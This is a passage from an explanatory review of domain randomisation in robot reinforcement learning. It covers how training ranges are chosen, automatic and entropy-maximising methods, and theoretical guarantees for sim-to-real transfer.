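| Narrow | Yes | No | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | Yes | Partly | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | Yes | Yes | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | Yes | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the extensive range, only about one training environment in 600 has all five values close to the defaults. A network can interpolate between environments, so it doesn't need to train on every combination. But when several parameters vary at once, a test environment can lie inside the range and still be unlike nearly everything in training. A similar effect may explain why some of Dai and colleagues' agents did badly on plain default colours.

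"Partly" also overstates how much the moderate range covers. It includes between a third and a half of the shifted values for each parameter. But only about one shifted environment in 84 would have all five values inside the range, so the 15 shifted tests probably include no such environment.

Hamed and colleagues published the transfer scores as box plots without numerical values, so the size of each gain is hard to state. They also tested only the best of several training runs for each combination of task, algorithm and width. If wide ranges cause more runs to fail, the results understate the harm of widening them.

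None of the three algorithms tested, including PPO, consistently coped better with randomisation than the others, so the results don't support the idea that PPO is popular for robots because it has this advantage. All the tests used the same simulator as training, so results on real robots could differ.

### Just outside the range

Whether a policy needs a wide range also depends on how quickly performance falls outside it. Dai and colleagues moved their camera by only one distance, so their test can't measure that rate. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (Steinmetz, Bottega and colleagues, 2026) varied one camera property at a time, starting inside its training range and moving progressively further outside it.

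Their network is a perception model, not a policy. It receives an image from a camera mounted high in a simulated room, along with the camera's approximate position, and maps the obstacles on the floor. The researchers trained it on 80,000 labelled scenes and scored each map by its intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true obstacles share divided by the total area that either covers. A perfect map scores 1.

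In training, the camera was at most 2.0 metres to either side of the middle of the room.

| Property | Training range | Outside the range | Further outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's sideways position | up to 2.0 m | 0.88 at 2.5 m | 0.48 at 3.0 m |
| Zoom | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.89 at 0.85 | 0.68 at 0.7 |
| Error in the reported camera pose | standard deviation 0.075 | – | 0.873 at 4 times that level |
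| Error in the camera's aim | up to 0.1 m | – | above 0.90 at 3 times that range |

Inside the ranges, the IoU was about 0.91. It fell very little over the first half metre beyond the limit, then by almost half over the next half metre. So performance can hold up just outside a range and drop sharply soon after.

The width of the rooms may explain the steep fall. They are 6 metres wide, so a camera 3.0 metres from the middle is level with the side wall, and its view may differ in kind from any in training. Either way, the good result at 2.5 metres did not predict the bad one at 3.0. The researchers didn't measure how often a robot using these maps would crash with the camera outside its range.

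The study also offers a way to handle a wide range of camera positions, which is to train the policy on maps from a supervised network instead of on images. When Steinmetz and colleagues used PPO to train a policy directly on images from one fixed external camera, it reached its goal 24.7% of the time, no better than a policy with no camera (25.8%). A PPO policy that received the network's maps succeeded 92.3% of the time, even though the camera's position varied. The network learned from labelled maps, which are much more informative than a reward. Because it handled the changing viewpoint, the policy only had to learn how to drive.

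### Choosing ranges by hand

Most researchers still set the ranges themselves. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones in simulation with these ranges:

- thrust, torque, drag and inertia within 10% of their estimated values
- mass within 5%
- a delay of up to 40 milliseconds before each action takes effect.

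The real drones flew at up to 22 metres per second with no further training. They completed all 13 of their solo time trials, and their best time over three laps was 16.07 seconds, compared with 17.11 for a five-time Swiss champion.

These ranges are narrower than the "narrow" setting in the 18-task study, but they didn't need to be wide because the simulator used real flight data and the drones shared a design and weighed within 3 grams (1.4%) of 220 grams. Geles and colleagues don't report a version without randomisation, so their success shows that the ranges were adequate, but not that they were necessary or the best choice.

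Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, used both narrow and wide ranges for a robot arm that assembles parts. They first measured the friction, inertia and delay of the arm's joints, which cut the typical error in simulated joint angles from about 7 degrees to less than 2. They then varied the joint friction and inertia by only 20% in either direction. They used much wider ranges for properties they hadn't measured, such as 20 to 200 grams for the mass of the part in the gripper. They say that they did not extensively tune the ranges, and they leave to future work whether narrower or wider ones would be better.

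Even accurate physics can make learning harder. Policies trained with the measured joint friction from the start explored poorly and often failed to learn. Yin and colleagues therefore started training without friction or delay, then gradually moved the simulator towards the measured values as the policies succeeded.

In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) also advises measuring first and then randomising what remains uncertain. Lee warns that a policy trained on widely different dynamics may act cautiously even on an ordinary robot, which matters most for fast or precise tasks. Lee also recommends preserving the links between parameters. If a simulator draws mass and inertia independently, for example, it can produce a heavy arm that is as easy to swing as a light one, which wastes training on a robot that can't exist.

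### Letting training set the ranges

*Automatic domain randomisation*, the method behind *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, widens each range only when the policy is ready for it:

1. Training starts with every parameter fixed at a single value.
2. In some episodes, the program draws all the parameters from their current ranges and trains the policy on the result.
3. In others, it sets one parameter to the upper or lower limit of its range, draws the rest as usual, and records how well the policy does.
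4. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them.
5. If the average is above a high threshold, the limit moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, the limit moves inwards. The program then clears the record and continues.

The policy therefore never faces the full range before it has learned to cope with a smaller one. To summarise the width of d ranges with limits a_i and b_i, the researchers use the entropy

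$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln(b_i - a_i)$$

Doubling every range adds about 0.69 to the measure of width. This measure depends on the units, since the same range has a larger value in centimetres than in metres. It is therefore useful for comparing two policies only if both were trained with the same randomised parameters, measured in the same units.

The researchers tested four policies on the real hand, with ten trials each. Two had trained for about two weeks, one with ranges set manually and the other with automatic ranges. The other two had trained with automatic ranges for several months. Of the two-week policies, the one with automatic ranges did somewhat better, but both long-trained policies did far better. Those policies had both wider ranges and much more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

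*Active Domain Randomization* (2019) keeps the range fixed and searches inside it for the environments most useful for training. As *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020) describes, search points called particles each set values for the simulator's parameters. The current policy runs in each of the resulting simulators and in a default one, and a second network learns to tell the two kinds of run apart. Particles get a higher reward when the runs are easy to tell apart, so they move towards conditions that change the policy's behaviour. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a further term pushes the particles apart so that they don't all settle on the same conditions.

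Different behaviour is only a rough sign of weakness. A policy that has learned the task well pushes a heavy box harder than a light one, so the method could spend time on conditions the policy already handles.

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) presents a third method, DORAEMON, which treats width as something to maximise. It looks for the most varied distribution p of parameters that still lets the policy π succeed often enough:

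$$\max_{p}\ H(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{\xi \sim p}\left(\pi \text{ succeeds in } \xi\right) \ge \alpha$$

The designer picks the success rate α, and the distribution widens gradually during training. In simulation, the resulting policies solved standard tasks over a much wider range of physics than policies from earlier methods. A real robot arm also pushed a box whose weight, centre of mass and friction were unknown to the policy. But α is an average across the simulators. If it is 80%, the policy could fail every time in a fifth of them, and those might be the ones that resemble the real robot.

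Automatic widening and DORAEMON both widen the ranges based on success in simulation, which can be misleading. Yin and colleagues' camera-based policy for inserting a peg succeeded 55% of the time in simulation and 85% on the real robot, while their policy for fitting a drawer succeeded 84% of the time in simulation and only 15% in reality. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the real tests also allowed a stuck robot to open its gripper and try again, but the drop for the drawer is large enough to show that high success in simulation doesn't prove the ranges include reality.

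Each of these methods also works only on parameters that somebody has already listed. If Dai and colleagues had applied automatic widening to their colours and textures, the colours could have become as varied as the simulator allowed and the entropy would have risen, but the camera would still have stayed in one place throughout training. Yin and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They randomised the delay in the arm's motors but not the delay from the cameras and the policy's calculations. The real robot moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, but it became jittery and performed much worse when they raised the calculation time to 60 milliseconds.

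### What theory can guarantee

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds that differ in unknown physical parameters, such as friction. They define the sim-to-real gap as the return that the best policy for the real world would earn, minus what the randomised policy earns there:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

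They prove limits on this gap and show that, under mild conditions, transfer can succeed without any real-world data. The result assumes that the set of simulated worlds includes the real one, and that training finds the policy with the best average return. The first assumption fails if real gears have slack that the simulator doesn't model, and the second can fail if learning is noisy over a wide range.

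The box example shows why memory is important in their analysis. With masses of 1 and 2, the best single force has an average squared error of 0.1 on every push, so the total error after 100 pushes is 10. A policy with memory can identify the mass from a first test push of force 1, which keeps its average total error at 0.125 however many pushes follow. The proof works in roughly the same way. It treats a policy with memory as a learner that works out which world it is in while acting, and puts an upper bound on the return it loses in the process.

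Results for simpler systems say more about training itself. The convergence proof by Nguyen-Le and Matni for linear systems relies on a narrow range, and their condition shows how narrow:

$$\mathrm{diam}(\Theta) \le \inf_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{50{,}000\,\max(\lVert\bar\theta\rVert, 1)\, J^{*}(\theta)^{6}}$$

Here Θ is the set of systems that training can draw, and its diameter is the largest distance between any two of them. The term θ̄ measures how large the systems' coefficients can be, and J* is the lowest cost that any controller could achieve on one system. Under the paper's assumptions, J* is at least 1, so the diameter can't exceed 0.00002. Varying a single coefficient of 1 by 10% in either direction gives a diameter of 0.2, which is 10,000 times that limit. If J* is 2 instead of 1, the limit shrinks by a factor of 64.

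Training may well converge with much wider ranges, because the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Nguyen-Le and Matni found in experiments that, for a fixed amount of computation, drawing new systems at every update produced better controllers than reusing a fixed set, with less variation between runs.
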